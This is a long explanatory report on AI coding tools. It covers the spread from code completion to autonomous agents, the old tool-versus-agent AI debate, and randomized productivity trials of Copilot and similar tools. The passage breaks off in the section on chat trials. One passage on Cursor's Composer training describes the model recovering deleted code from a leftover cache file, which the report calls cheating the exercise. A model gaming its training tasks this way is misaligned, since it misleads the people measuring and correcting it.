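# From Code Completion to Coding Agents: How Much of the Usefulness Needed Autonomy

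## The three kinds of coding tool and the question they raise

AI coding tools come in three main kinds. Code completion, or autocomplete, suggests the next words or lines as a programmer types, and the programmer accepts or rejects each suggestion. A chat assistant answers questions and writes code in a conversation, but the programmer has to paste the code into the project, run it and test it. A coding agent reads and edits files, runs commands and uses the results to choose its next step, repeating this until the task is done or it gives up.

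Code completion came into wide use in 2022, chat in 2023 and agents in 2025. Companies and researchers report larger gains for agents than for the earlier tools. Letting the model act for itself may explain the larger gains, but the models also improved a great deal over those years, and the products became easier to use. How much each of these contributed matters outside programming too, because it bears on an old debate in AI safety about whether "tool AI", which only answers, can be as useful as AI that acts.

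### How software gets changed

A software project is a collection of text files, the codebase, which programmers keep in a shared store called a repository. Most public projects are hosted on GitHub, a website owned by Microsoft. When someone notices a fault or wants a new feature, they write a report called an issue.

A commit is a set of related edits that a programmer saves with a short description, and anyone on the project can undo it later. When the whole piece of work is ready, often after several commits, the programmer opens a pull request, which asks colleagues to review it. They may ask for changes before either merging the work into the main version or rejecting it. From time to time the project publishes a release, which is a numbered version for people to install.

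*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes software work as a hierarchy: lines of code make up files, files make up commits, and then come pull requests, projects and releases. Each level takes its own effort, so a tool can greatly increase the number of commits without increasing releases much. How useful a tool appears in a study can therefore depend on which level the study measures.

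### One bug, four ways of working

OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025), which announced the Codex agent, uses a real bug report as an example. Astropy, a code library for astronomers, has a function that determines which outputs of a mathematical model depend on which inputs. For two independent straight-line models side by side, the function correctly shows that each output depends only on its own input. When the same pair is nested inside a larger model, it wrongly shows that each of the two outputs depends on both inputs. The person who filed the report was not sure that this was a bug.

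With code completion, the programmer reads the report, searches the codebase for the function, follows the calls from file to file to find the suspicious line, and puts the cursor there. The tool can contribute little until this point, when it proposes a replacement based on the surrounding code. The programmer accepts it or types something else, runs the project's tests (small programs that check whether the software gives the expected answers), and works out what to try if one fails.

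A chat assistant can take over some of the diagnosis. The programmer pastes in the report and the function and asks what is wrong, and the model may well name the faulty line and rewrite it. The programmer still has to copy the answer back, run the tests and, if they fail, paste the error into the conversation to start the loop again. Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Code with Me or for Me?*, observed this with 20 students who used GitHub's Copilot, mostly through its chat panel. The students always ran the code themselves, and one reported spending about eight minutes getting the project's software environment to work.

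The programmer gives a supervised agent the report and watches it work. *Introducing GitHub Copilot agent mode (preview)* (Nikolic, 2025) describes software that sends the model the request, a summary of the project's structure and a list of tools for tasks such as searching the project, reading a file or running a command. The model picks the relevant files, proposes edits and commands, receives the errors and test output, and repeats the process. The programmer approves each terminal command and can undo the last edit. Some papers call this a "sync" agent.

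With an unattended agent, the programmer assigns the issue and leaves. GitHub explained at the launch that Copilot's version boots a virtual machine, copies the repository, searches the code, and pushes commits to a draft pull request as it works. It then tags the programmer for review. If a project requires reviews, the person who requested the work cannot approve it. Papers that call supervised agents "sync" call unattended ones "async".

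| | Code completion | Chat assistant | Supervised agent | Unattended agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the file | Programmer | Programmer, perhaps with advice | Agent | Agent |
| Writes the change | Programmer, with proposed lines | Model; programmer pastes it in | Agent; programmer accepts it | Agent |
| Runs the tests | Programmer | Programmer | Agent, once the programmer approves | Agent |
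| Decides what comes next | Programmer | Programmer | Agent; programmer can step in | Agent, until review |

The categories in the last two columns overlap. Demirer and colleagues point out that Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code can be used in either way, and that the two uses differ in the size of the task and how closely the developer watches.

### What an agent adds, taken apart

"Agent" is a bundle, and researchers can test most of its contents separately.

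- Access to the whole codebase. A chat assistant can have this too. In 2023 Copilot's chat already had a command that pointed it at the programmer's whole workspace, so a study can supply the same files to a model that takes no actions.
- Running code. An ordinary program can run the tests on whatever a model writes, and the model need not ask for it.
- Repeated correction. Here the model receives the test results and tries again. One can cap the number of attempts at one, two or ten and see what each extra attempt buys.
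- Working unwatched. The same agent can run with or without a person approving its commands.
- Running several at once. This saves waiting time, and it mostly depends on the agents working unwatched, since nobody can follow six of them closely.

Existing products already combine these in different ways. Chen and colleagues describe Copilot's "edit" mode, in which the person chooses the files and the model proposes changes directly in them. This removes the pasting without adding a loop. In their product comparison, Replit's agent creates and edits files and acts autonomously but does not run terminal commands.

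### Automation and agency

Automation means doing a whole task without a person intervening. Agency, as used here, means choosing and carrying out one's own next steps based on the results so far, without a person deciding each one. People tend to confuse the two, but answering this question requires distinguishing them.

A fixed pipeline is a program that calls a model in an order set by a programmer. Given the astropy report, it finds the relevant code, writes a fix, runs the tests, and submits the fix if they pass. It can work through a thousand bug reports overnight with nobody present, but the model never chooses the next step, so this is automation without agency. A supervised agent whose owner approves every command is nearly the opposite. The model chooses the steps, but the owner can veto them and has to be there to approve each one.

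Economists' models of these tools generally track automation. Demirer and colleagues write the useful work done at each rung of their ladder as

e = B·h₁ + min(a, φ·h₂)

where h₁ is the effort a developer spends producing work directly and h₂ the effort spent reviewing what the AI produced. B is a multiplier on the developer's own effort, and a tool that raises it "augments" the developer. The quantity of AI output is a, and φ is how much of that output one unit of reviewing can clear. The "min" means that AI output beyond what people can review adds nothing. Partial automation is any φ above zero, and full automation is the limit where φ grows without bound and review becomes unnecessary.

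In this scheme, completion raises B for lines of code and has no effect at higher levels. Supervised agents produce lines and files for review and help the developer with commits and pull requests, while unattended agents produce all four. None of the tools has a role at the level of projects or releases. The scheme organises the evidence sensibly, but no term in the equation represents who chose the order of the steps. A fixed pipeline and an agent that delivered equally reviewable fixes would get the same φ, so evidence that automation is useful does not yet show that it is useful to let an agent choose its own steps.

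### From Copilot to parallel agents

GitHub released Copilot to individual developers on June 21, 2022, at $10 a month. It suggested code in the editor, though GitHub (2022) called it an "AI pair programmer". ChatGPT followed that November, and developers were soon using it to explain unfamiliar code and track down errors, copying text between the chat and their editor. GitHub then brought chat into the editor, opening a test version to business customers in July 2023 and later to individuals. By the end of December, chat was part of every Copilot plan and ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. In the announcement (GitHub, 2023), staff described fairly modest uses: translating an application from JavaScript to Java, writing tests, and recalling a command's options.

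Supervised agents reached a wide public in early 2025. Anthropic released Claude Code in February, and Copilot's agent mode entered preview on February 24. The startup Cognition had already introduced an unattended agent, Devin, in 2024. OpenAI followed with Codex on May 16, 2025, and GitHub with Copilot's coding agent on May 19. GitHub (2025) at first recommended its agent for "low-to-medium complexity tasks in well-tested codebases". Codex typically took one to 30 minutes per task, and OpenAI conceded that delegating was slower than editing interactively.

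Use has since shifted toward agents. Cursor, a popular AI code editor, had 2.5 times as many completion users as agent users in March 2025. About a year later it had twice as many agent users as completion users, according to InfoQ's *Cursor 3 Introduces Agent-First Interface, Moving beyond the IDE Model*. On GitHub, agents started 17% of pull requests in March 2026 and more than 40% in September, when the count reached 110 million, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's* (2026). "Started" means that an agent wrote the first draft. The figure doesn't measure how many of those drafts people merged, or how much they rewrote first. By October 2026 Copilot could run agents on several repositories in parallel, and a developer could move one session between the editor, the command line and the web, according to *GitHub Universe* (Constantin,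 2026).

### Two changes at once

In 2021, "Codex" was the OpenAI model that went on to power the original Copilot. In 2025, OpenAI gave the name to an agent, as Visual Studio Magazine's *The Return of Codex AI* (2025) noted, and that agent ran on a different model, codex-1. Comparing Copilot in 2022 with Codex in 2025 therefore can't separate the effect of autonomy from the effect of a newer model. Claude Code has the same problem, because Anthropic announced it together with a new model in *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*.

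Sorting this out takes four measurements, not two:

| | Without agency | With agency |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | A: Copilot's completion in 2022 | B: an older model placed in an agent loop |
| Newer model | C: a newer model in completion, chat or a fixed pipeline | D: the agents of 2025 and after |

Most before-and-after stories compare A with D. Comparing C with D isolates the effect of agency because the model is the same, while comparing B with D isolates the effect of the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that out of 100 bugs A fixes 5, B fixes 8, C fixes 40 and D fixes 70. The total gain is 65. Agency adds 3 fixes with the older model and 30 with the newer one, so 27 of the 65 require both agency and the newer model, and no single share of the gain is the correct one to assign to autonomy. For someone deciding today whether to let a model act, the useful number is D minus C,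 because they are not choosing between today's agents and the models of 2022.

Even comparisons between these cells are imperfect. OpenAI trained codex-1 on real coding tasks to keep running tests until they passed, so part of what makes it a better model is its skill as an agent. Removing its loop would therefore handicap it in a way that would not apply to a model trained only to chat. The tasks people bring can also differ. Nikolic advised users to stay with edit mode for well-defined jobs and switch to agent mode for open-ended ones. Under that advice, C and D share an editor but are used for different work.

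### Three explanations and what each predicts

The first possible cause is agency. A failed test provides information that wasn't available when the first fix was written, and a model that can act on it should solve problems that a model answering once cannot. If this is the main cause, D should do much better than C even when both have the same files and the same model. The gap should be widest on tasks where the crucial fact appears only when the code runs. A fixed pipeline should not be able to close the gap, because the useful next step differs from bug to bug.

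If better models account for most of the usefulness, C should come close to D, and B should stay poor. Chat and fixed pipelines should improve with every new model, and gains among agent users should jump when a new model comes out rather than when a new way of working does. Nikolic hints at this, reporting that moving to Claude 3.7 Sonnet brought significant improvements in the same agent mode. But this was the impression of the team that built the mode, based on early testing and reported without figures.

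The remaining explanation is convenience, together with sellers' incentives. On this account, the model in the chat window could have produced the same fix, but few people have the patience to keep copying error messages back and forth. A patient programmer at C should therefore match D's results but take longer. Usage should depend on defaults, prices and button placement as much as on results. Sellers also have an incentive to promote agents because agents make many model calls for each request.

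Convenience and agency are hard to separate in practice, as the setup work in the study by Chen and colleagues shows. Students using the agent hardly had to mention setup, because the agent handled it. Installing software, reading the error and trying something else is agency by the definition above, but it is also a chore that the student with Copilot finished alone in eight minutes. Researchers who count only correct fixes will miss most of that saving, while those who count only the programmer's minutes may credit agency with a job that a prepared setup script could have done.

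## What theory predicted about tools and agents

The argument over whether an AI must act to be useful is older than any of these products. It began among people worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a future system as capable as a person at any intellectual task. They asked whether such a system could do most of its good by giving advice. They seldom discussed programming, but their arguments imply fairly definite predictions about it.

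### Karnofsky's case for tools

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought an AGI could work like Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driving to the user, who can change the settings and look again. He divided such a program into two steps. The first calculates which action would best achieve a goal, given a fixed set of data. In the second, an agent carries out the action, while a tool describes it to the user, along with its likely effects and the alternatives. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate these steps in nearly all existing software, and so could choose whether to build a tool or an agent. He wrote that an AGI in tool mode could be "extraordinarily useful but far more safe" than one in agent mode.

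He had sketched the program a year earlier in an email exchange with Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype. The version in Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) comes down to

A* = argmaxₐ U(f(a, D))

where D is the data, f predicts the outcome of an action a, and U scores that outcome against the user's goal. The program tries every action, keeps the best one, A*, and prints it. Changing the last line from "report" to "execute" would make it an agent. All the difficult thinking happens in f, which is the same in both versions, so on this picture an agent chooses no better than a tool does.

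Tallinn replied that anyone could turn the tool into an agent by adding a "main loop" that kept querying the predictor, and that competing groups would feel pressure to cut the time their systems spent waiting for human input. Karnofsky agreed that the loop was probably easy to add and that the pressure was real, but he gave the pressure little weight because he expected the first group with such a system to gain a decisive lead. A system administrator commenting under Karnofsky's post described a similar progression in ordinary office automation, where people first write a program that answers a question and then, once the answers prove reliable, let it act with as little human input as possible.

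The fixed data set D is the weak point for programming, because the information needed to fix a bug often doesn't exist until someone runs the code. Karnofsky's answer to the general form of this worry was that a tool could have a few safe, preapproved ways of fetching data and would explain what else it needed and why. People could stop reviewing some steps once those steps had proved reliable.

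A chat assistant that replies "run this test and send me the output" follows that design exactly. A model that runs tests in an isolated copy of the project comes close, even if it picks the tests itself. Such a model has agency by the definition used earlier, but Karnofsky might still have counted it as a tool. It falls more clearly outside his category once it can change the real project or run any command. Evidence that a test-running loop is useful therefore weakens a strict version of his view, in which the data never changes, much more than a looser version that allows changes to an isolated copy.

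### The human as the slow step

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI and statistics, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that tools would lose to agents because agents are worth more money and are more intelligent.

The economic argument for agents starts with the premise that people want to reach their destination, not just receive good directions. A person who must approve or carry out every step also limits how fast the work gets done. If human oversight takes up half the time a trading program needs for each decision, improving the program can at most double its speed. The person may also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where humans play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. Gwern reports that by about 2007, human mistakes, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games.

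The same thing happens in debugging by chat. Suppose the model takes one minute to propose a fix, and the programmer takes four to paste it in, run the tests and copy back the error. A model ten times faster cuts each round from 5 minutes to 4.1, which allows 22% more rounds an hour. If software does the programmer's steps in one minute, a round with the original model takes 2 minutes, a 2.5-fold gain. With the faster model, the same change cuts the round from 4.1 minutes to 1.1, a 3.7-fold gain. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Gwern expected the pressure to remove people to grow as models improve. The argument is limited, though, because a simple script could make this particular saving without choosing anything.

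### Amdahl's law

The general rule behind these sums is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to work out how much a whole process gains when one part of it speeds up. If a part takes up a fraction p of the total time and becomes s times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If a developer works 40 hours a week and spends 10 of them writing code, doubling the speed of writing saves 5 hours. The developer can then produce in 35 hours what used to take 40, so output per hour rises by about 14%. If code appeared instantly, the same work would take 30 hours and output per hour would rise by 33%. No code-writing tool can raise output by more than that, however good its model, as long as the rest of the work still takes 30 hours.

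The share of the job spent writing code is uncertain. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly puts it at about 20% and concludes that removing it would give a 20% speedup, though saving 20% of the time would actually raise output by 25%. *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* reports that the consultancy Bain put writing and testing together at 25–35% of the software life cycle, which would raise the maximum gain in output to between 33% and 54%. These shares are too imprecise for a forecast to the nearest percent, but they all rule out a tenfold gain from faster typing.

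An agent can raise the maximum gain in output by doing more of the work. If writing code, searching the codebase, running tests and tracking down errors filled half of a 40-hour week, an agent that did all of it could at most double output. Time spent checking the agent's work reduces that gain. If the agent removes 20 hours of work but adds 8 hours of checking, the week's work takes 28 hours and output rises by 43%. If checking takes 20 hours, there is no gain.

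The formula assumes that developers do tasks one at a time and that the mix of work stays the same. A developer who starts a second task while an agent handles the first avoids waiting but still has to check the agent's work. People may also write software they would otherwise have skipped when code takes less effort to produce. Both effects could raise the gain above the formula's estimate, while review and coordination lower it. Demirer and colleagues found that gains were smaller for finished software than for commits.

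### Why acting might improve the answers

Gwern's second argument is that an agent can give better answers than a tool, as well as faster ones. A system that chooses what to look at, how long to think and which experiment to try next can learn more from the same effort than one that takes whatever data it receives.

Gwern cites a result about a simplified learning problem. To reach an error rate ε, a learner given random examples needs a number of them proportional to 1/ε, while one that chooses its own examples needs a number proportional to log(1/ε). Programmers use the same method to find bugs. Suppose one of 1,024 successive versions of a program introduced a bug, and every version since has it. Testing the middle version shows which half to search, and repeating this on the remaining half finds the version that introduced the bug in ten tests. Ten tests chosen in advance would only divide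 the history into 11 stretches, leaving about 93 versions to search.

This large advantage comes entirely from using each result to choose the next test, which does not require a model. Git, the program most developers use to store versions of their code, has a command that performs this search by a fixed rule. Gwern's argument is therefore a strong reason to expect feedback to improve answers, but the model's own choices add something only where no fixed rule would work, such as when an odd value in an error message points to a file that the bug report never mentioned.

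Gwern also counts choices made during training as agency. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google DeepMind, first learned to predict human moves, then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself. Once trained, such a program can display its best move and let a person place the stone. So a program may need to act to learn a skill but not to use it. The same could be true of a coding model that was trained for months in a loop and now answers questions in a chat window. If it did nearly as well in chat as in a loop, that would be evidence against the need for agency in use, but would be little evidence about whether the model could have become so good without acting in training.

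### The superset proof

Gwern also offers what the essay calls a "trivial proof". An agent can always choose to do nothing except communicate, which makes it a tool. Whatever a tool can do, an agent can therefore do as well. If T is the set of strategies open to a tool, G the larger set open to an agent, and V(π) the value of following strategy π, then

max V(π) over G ≥ max V(π) over T

because adding options cannot lower the best one available.

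The mathematics is sound, but it compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool. Gwern says that to match the best possible agent, a real one needs enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help and a long enough horizon for exploration to be worthwhile. An agent that doesn't meet these conditions can do worse than a tool built on the same model. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model fixes 80% of simple bugs by answering directly but only 60% if it explores first, because it changes code that was already correct. On bugs that depend on what happens when the program runs, it fixes 30% directly and 70% by exploring. If four bugs in five are simple, always answering directly fixes 70% of the total and always exploring fixes 62%. The proof applies to an agent that knows when to explore, which would fix 78%.

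The inequality also holds if agents and tools are equally intelligent, and Gwern concedes that a reader might accept the proof and still believe they are. The inequality doesn't specify the size of any gap, and it leaves out the programmer, who can take the actions that a chat assistant can't.

### The forklift

By 2023, GPT models looked like Karnofsky's tool. They learned mainly by predicting the next piece of text in a huge fixed collection, and they could answer questions on almost anything. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023), compared such a model to a forklift. A weak person and a forklift can together lift more than a champion weightlifter. In the same way, a person or a small agent program could use the intelligence of a large model that has no goals of its own.

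Barak's main evidence was how developers used their computing power. Training a model takes far too many small adjustments for each one to wait for an action and its reward. He estimated that 99.9% of the computation behind an agent built on a model like GPT-4 would have gone into prediction, and only the remainder into making it act. In the discussion below the post, he departed from Karnofsky's claim, writing that he didn't expect tools alone to bring the same economic benefits and agreeing that people would build useful agents. One commenter accepted that prediction alone yields mostly intelligence and little agency, but replied that such a model is very easy to turn into an agent and that competition would push people to do it.

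The 99.9% figure is now outdated. Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes a "massive shift" from scaling up prediction to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different actions and training strengthens those that earn a reward. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI used one base model for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, so 18 months of gains came from training done after the base model was built. However, some of that training rewarded reasoning on problems with checkable answers, which involves no action in the outside world.

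Coding models give a more direct test. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and 85% of the total computation went into Cursor's own additional training, according to Cursor's *Composer* (2026). Some of that training was further prediction on code, so less than 85% went into learning by acting, but the base model's share is at most 15%. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes one exercise in which an agent deletes a feature from a working codebase, the model has to rebuild it, and the project's tests determine the reward. In one case the model found a leftover cache file and recovered part of the deleted code from it. Only a system that can look around could have made that discovery, though it was also a way of cheating on the exercise.

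The results from the previous version support both sides. Rush reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that better prediction in the first phase reliably led to a better agent, as Barak would expect. But reinforcement learning raised both the model's average result and its best result out of several attempts, which Rush takes as a sign that the model was learning new ways to solve problems. A thin layer that only steered existing knowledge should mostly have improved the average.

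Accurately measuring the share of computation spent on agency would not be enough to determine how much agency contributes to usefulness. For example, connecting a finished model to a test runner requires no training, but it might double the number of bugs the model fixes.

### What each view predicts for programming

For coding tools, the four positions differ most on what happens when someone puts an existing model in a loop.

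| | Completion and chat | Where they stall | Same model in an agent loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's tool view | Deliver most of the benefit | Where nobody can gather the facts the tool asks for | Much the same answers, with less effort |
| Gwern's economic argument | Help until the person's own steps dominate | Pasting, running and approving | Saves time, whether or not answers improve |
| Gwern's intelligence argument | Fix bugs that are visible in the text | Bugs that only show up when the code runs | More correct answers |
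| Barak's forklift | Improve with every stronger model | Where the base model lacks the knowledge | Useful, but limited by the base model |

Gwern presents the economic and intelligence arguments together, but either could hold without the other. Suppose an agent and a careful programmer using chat both fix the same 60 bugs out of 100, but the agent takes one hour of the programmer's attention and chat takes ten. Autonomy is then worth paying for even though it didn't improve the fixes. Now suppose the agent fixes 70, but its patches are long and somebody has to read them all. If the reading takes more time than the ten extra fixes save, the agent is a worse purchase even though it is more intelligent.

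Tests that run the same model with and without a loop provide evidence on the intelligence argument, but the economic argument is about how people spend their time. Under Amdahl's law, the gain from faster coding depends on how much of the work is coding, which varies by setting. In a short exercise with a clear specification, writing code might take 90% of the time, and doubling its speed would raise output by 82%. The same tool would raise output by 14% in the 40-hour week above. A large gain from code completion in an experiment and a small one in a company could therefore both be correct.

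## Controlled trials of code completion and chat

A controlled trial assigns programmers at random to work with a tool or without it. With enough people, the two groups should differ only in the tool, which isn't true of developers who chose Copilot and those who didn't. Researchers ran most trials of code completion before agents were widely available, and the results range from no measurable gain to more than double the speed.

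### Early trials that found no gain

Before Copilot existed, Xu, Vasilescu and Neubig (2021), in *In-IDE Code Generation from Natural Language*, tested a plugin they had built for a Python editor. A programmer typed a request in English, such as "sort list x in reverse order", and the plugin offered code from a neural network and from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Thirty-one people worked on 14 small tasks, with and without the plugin. They generally enjoyed using it, but it did not make them faster or more accurate.

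*Expectation vs. Experience* (Vaithilingam, Zhang and Glassman, 2022) reused three of those tasks to test Copilot itself: deleting columns from a data file, collecting the links on a web page and plotting a graph. Its 24 participants, all but one of them students, each did one task with Copilot and another with IntelliSense, an older tool that suggests one word at a time. They averaged 9 minutes 18 seconds with Copilot and 10 minutes 23 seconds with IntelliSense. The p-value was 0.53, so if the two tools were equally fast, a gap at least this large would appear in about half of such experiments.

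Five participants failed to finish within the 20-minute limit when using Copilot, compared with two when using IntelliSense, a difference that could be due to chance. In three of the five cases, Copilot supplied wrong code and the participant got stuck debugging it. Even so, 19 of the 24 participants preferred Copilot, often because it gave them a starting point and saved them from searching online.

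The trial was too small to detect a modest gain. Based on the p-value, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about two and a half minutes slower to four and a half minutes faster. That range is consistent with a useful tool, but not with one that halved the average time on these tasks. The researchers in both early trials worked at universities and had no stake in selling Copilot.

### The web server experiment

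The best-known figure comes from a trial that Microsoft and GitHub staff ran in May and June 2022, just before Copilot went on sale. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, hired 95 programmers through the freelancing site Upwork and gave Copilot to 45 of them at random. All participants had to write a toy web server in JavaScript that read a request as a string of text and returned the right response, but didn't handle real network traffic. Timing ended when the program passed 12 tests, which participants could see from the start. They earned between $160 for finishing within half an hour and $20 for taking more than two and a half hours. The control group could search the web and use Stack Overflow as usual.

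The 35 people who finished in each group took an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 without it, a reduction of 55.8% (95% confidence interval 21% to 89%). Four people in the control group took more than 300 minutes, but the researchers found that dropping them didn't change the conclusion. Participants underestimated the benefit, putting it at 35% on average.

Sida Peng worked at Microsoft, which owns GitHub, and two of the other three authors worked at GitHub. An automatic test determined when each person had finished, so the companies had little room to bias the measurements, but they chose the task. It was a routine, self-contained program with a complete specification and ready-made tests, which are close to ideal conditions for code completion. The researchers acknowledged that gains might differ on other tasks and that they hadn't examined code quality.

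### Three companies

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) measured Copilot's effect on ordinary work by analysing experiments at Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and an unnamed large electronics manufacturer. At Microsoft and Accenture, a random group of developers got access to Copilot months before the rest. At the manufacturer, everyone got it within about six weeks, in random order. The main outcome was the number of pull requests a developer completed each week.

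| Company | Trial period | Developers | Increase in pull requests among users | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | September 2022 to April 2023 | 1,746 | 27% | 13 points |
| Accenture | July to December 2023 | 320 | 18% | 19 points |
| Unnamed manufacturer | September to October 2023 | 3,054 | 54% | 43 points |
| Combined | | 4,867 after exclusions | 26% | 10 points |

The true value probably lies within two standard errors of the combined estimate, or between about 6% and 46%. The researchers gave more weight to the more precise estimates, so Microsoft accounts for nearly two thirds of the total weight. Neither of the other two companies shows a clear effect on pull requests on its own. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, the version published in *Management Science*, Cui and colleagues acknowledge that each experiment is noisy and that results vary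 between them.

The 26% applies to developers who took up Copilot because of the trial, and many with access didn't. In the first two weeks at Microsoft only 8.5% of those offered it signed up, and reminders the following February brought the figure to 42.5%. To estimate the effect on users, the researchers in essence divided the effect of the offer by the difference in uptake:

effect on users = effect of the offer / difference in uptake

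During the first 29 weeks at Microsoft, offering developers the tool raised pull requests by 3.9%. Uptake over that period was on average only about 18 percentage points higher among developers who were offered it than among those who weren't, so the estimated effect on users was 3.9 / 0.18, or about 22%. The 27% in the table comes from a calculation that gives more weight to the weeks when uptake differed most. Across Microsoft and Accenture, the offer alone raised pull requests by 4.7%, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. A manager deciding whether to buy licences in 2022 would have cared about the effect of the offer, though uptake later rose well above its early level.

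The division also assumes that the offer affected output only through the use of Copilot. That seems safe when the offer was an email, but slightly less safe at Accenture, where the treatment group was also invited to a training session and managers encouraged their teams to adopt the tool. In another Accenture trial, a layoff affected 42% of the participants and left no data on who used Copilot. Including that trial, with conservative assumptions about the missing data, lowers the combined estimate to 21%.

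Two of the six authors, Peng and Sonia Jaffe, worked at Microsoft. MIT Sloan, the business school where Mert Demirer works, reports that the companies designed and ran the experiments and the researchers analysed the data. Peng and Demirer also co-wrote the web server study, so the two most cited figures on Copilot come from overlapping teams.

### Google's trial

In the summer of 2024, Google tested its own tools on a task closer to its engineers' normal work. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 of the company's software engineers a change spanning ten files and 474 lines of unfamiliar code. The engineers had to turn the code into a service that logged messages from a made-up product, update the tests and get everything to pass. Half could use three features: code completion, a tool that adapted pasted code to its surroundings, and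 a box for requesting edits in plain English. None of them ran the code or chose a next step.

Engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average, and those without it took 114. The researchers analysed the logarithm of the time, which limits the influence of a few very slow sessions, and found a statistically significant difference (p = 0.038). By chance, the AI group had more people who coded at least five hours a day, and such people generally finished faster. After adjusting for daily coding time, seniority and experience with AI, the researchers estimated that AI reduced the time by 21%, but the interval ran from 40% less time to 3% more (p = 0.086).

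All the authors worked at Google, and they acknowledged that evaluating their own team's tools risked bias. Google did not sell these internal tools to outside developers, so the incentive was to justify the company's investment in them.

### Why the laboratory figure is so much larger

People often describe the web server result as about twice the company result, 56% against 26%. The two percentages measure different things, though. The first is a reduction in time and the second an increase in output. If a tool cuts the time for a task by a fraction t, output per hour rises by

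1 / (1 − t) − 1

A 55.8% saving in time means 126% more output per hour, nearly five times the gain at the companies. Google's 21% saving means about 27% more output per hour, almost the same as the gain at the companies.

Cui and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because Copilot suits some real tasks less well than the web server task, and because coding is only part of a developer's job. We can check the second reason with Amdahl's law. If Copilot sped up coding by a factor of 2.26, as it did in the web server task, and left everything else unchanged, developers who spent 37% of their working time coding would produce 26% more. At 25–35%, the share that Bain gives for writing and testing combined, output would rise by 16–24%. The rest of the job could therefore account for most of the gap by itself.

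Google's engineers had no meetings or other duties during the task, yet they gained far less than the freelancers, which suggests that such duties don't fully explain the difference. Paradis and colleagues think the main reason is that the Upwork group probably varied much more in skill than full-time Google staff. A six-week trial at ANZ Bank makes this explanation less convincing. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) summarises the trial, in which about 100 participants solved self-contained Python problems 42% faster with Copilot.

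The kind of task fits all these results better. The freelancers and the bank's participants wrote small programs from scratch, while Google's engineers first had to understand existing code and the company's infrastructure. Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026) review the evidence in *Vibe Coding* and conjecture that AI's gains are real on new code but shrink or reverse on mature codebases, though they found no study designed to test this.

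Some of the gap may also be due to chance. The low end of the web server interval, a 21% saving in time, is equivalent to 27% more output, so the experiment doesn't strictly contradict the company trials.

### Who gained most

Less experienced developers usually gained more from completion, although the evidence is weaker than the claim's frequent repetition suggests. In the web server trial, each extra year of experience was associated with about eight fewer minutes saved, a result just short of statistical significance. At ANZ Bank, the people least proficient in Python gained most. At Microsoft, Cui and colleagues estimated that pull requests rose by 39% among developers who had been at the company for less than the median time and by 13% among the rest. The confidence intervals are wide, and the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.21). By the end of the data, 82% of the newer staff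 had adopted Copilot, compared with 72% of the rest.

Novices may have more to gain from a suggestion that an expert could have typed without thinking. In Google's data, however, senior engineers appeared to gain more, though the difference was far from statistically significant. Paradis and colleagues suggest that on complex tasks the user still needs enough skill to check and edit what the AI writes. Experience also matters for interpreting later trials, since *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports that AI slowed down experienced developers working on their own projects.

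### What a count of pull requests leaves out

Developers at Microsoft completed about 0.86 pull requests a week before the trial, so a 27% increase is roughly one extra pull request a month. The count doesn't measure how large or useful the extra work was, or how long colleagues spent reviewing it. If Copilot led developers to split their work into smaller pull requests, the count would rise even if they wrote no more software. Cui and colleagues think the typical size of a pull request stays fairly stable within a company. However, commits rose by only 14%, an increase that could be due to chance.

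Records from Microsoft showed no sign of falling quality. The share of reviewers who approved a pull request rose by about a tenth from 60%, with no clear change in the number of comments, the number of conflicts with other people's edits or the time until the code was merged. But at Accenture, developers compiled their code almost twice as often, and the success rate of those builds fell by 17%. They may have been compiling to check whether the suggestions they had accepted worked, which would make the number of builds a poor measure of progress.

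Borg and colleagues tested whether AI assistance makes code harder for other developers to change later. In the first phase, developers added a feature to a web application with or without an AI assistant. New developers then received one of these versions at random and extended it without AI. Nearly all of the 151 participants were professionals. Code written with AI did not take significantly more or less time to extend than code written without it, and the quality of the result was about the same. The lead author works for CodeScene, which sells the code-quality score used in the study but does not sell the assistants. The study covered one round of changes to a small application, so it can't show how AI assistance affects a large codebase over several years.

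For completion alone, Demirer and colleagues' observational study of GitHub put the gain at 36% for commits but only 10% for releases.

### Trials of chat assistants

Fewer trials have tested chat than completion, and more of their participants were students. The largest, *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024), tested both. It gave 243 people 35 minutes to solve as many short Python tasks as they could. A control group had no AI, and the others had either completion or chat, powered by models of different strengths. The researchers paired completion and chat versions from the same model family so they could compare the two kinds of help at roughly the same model quality.

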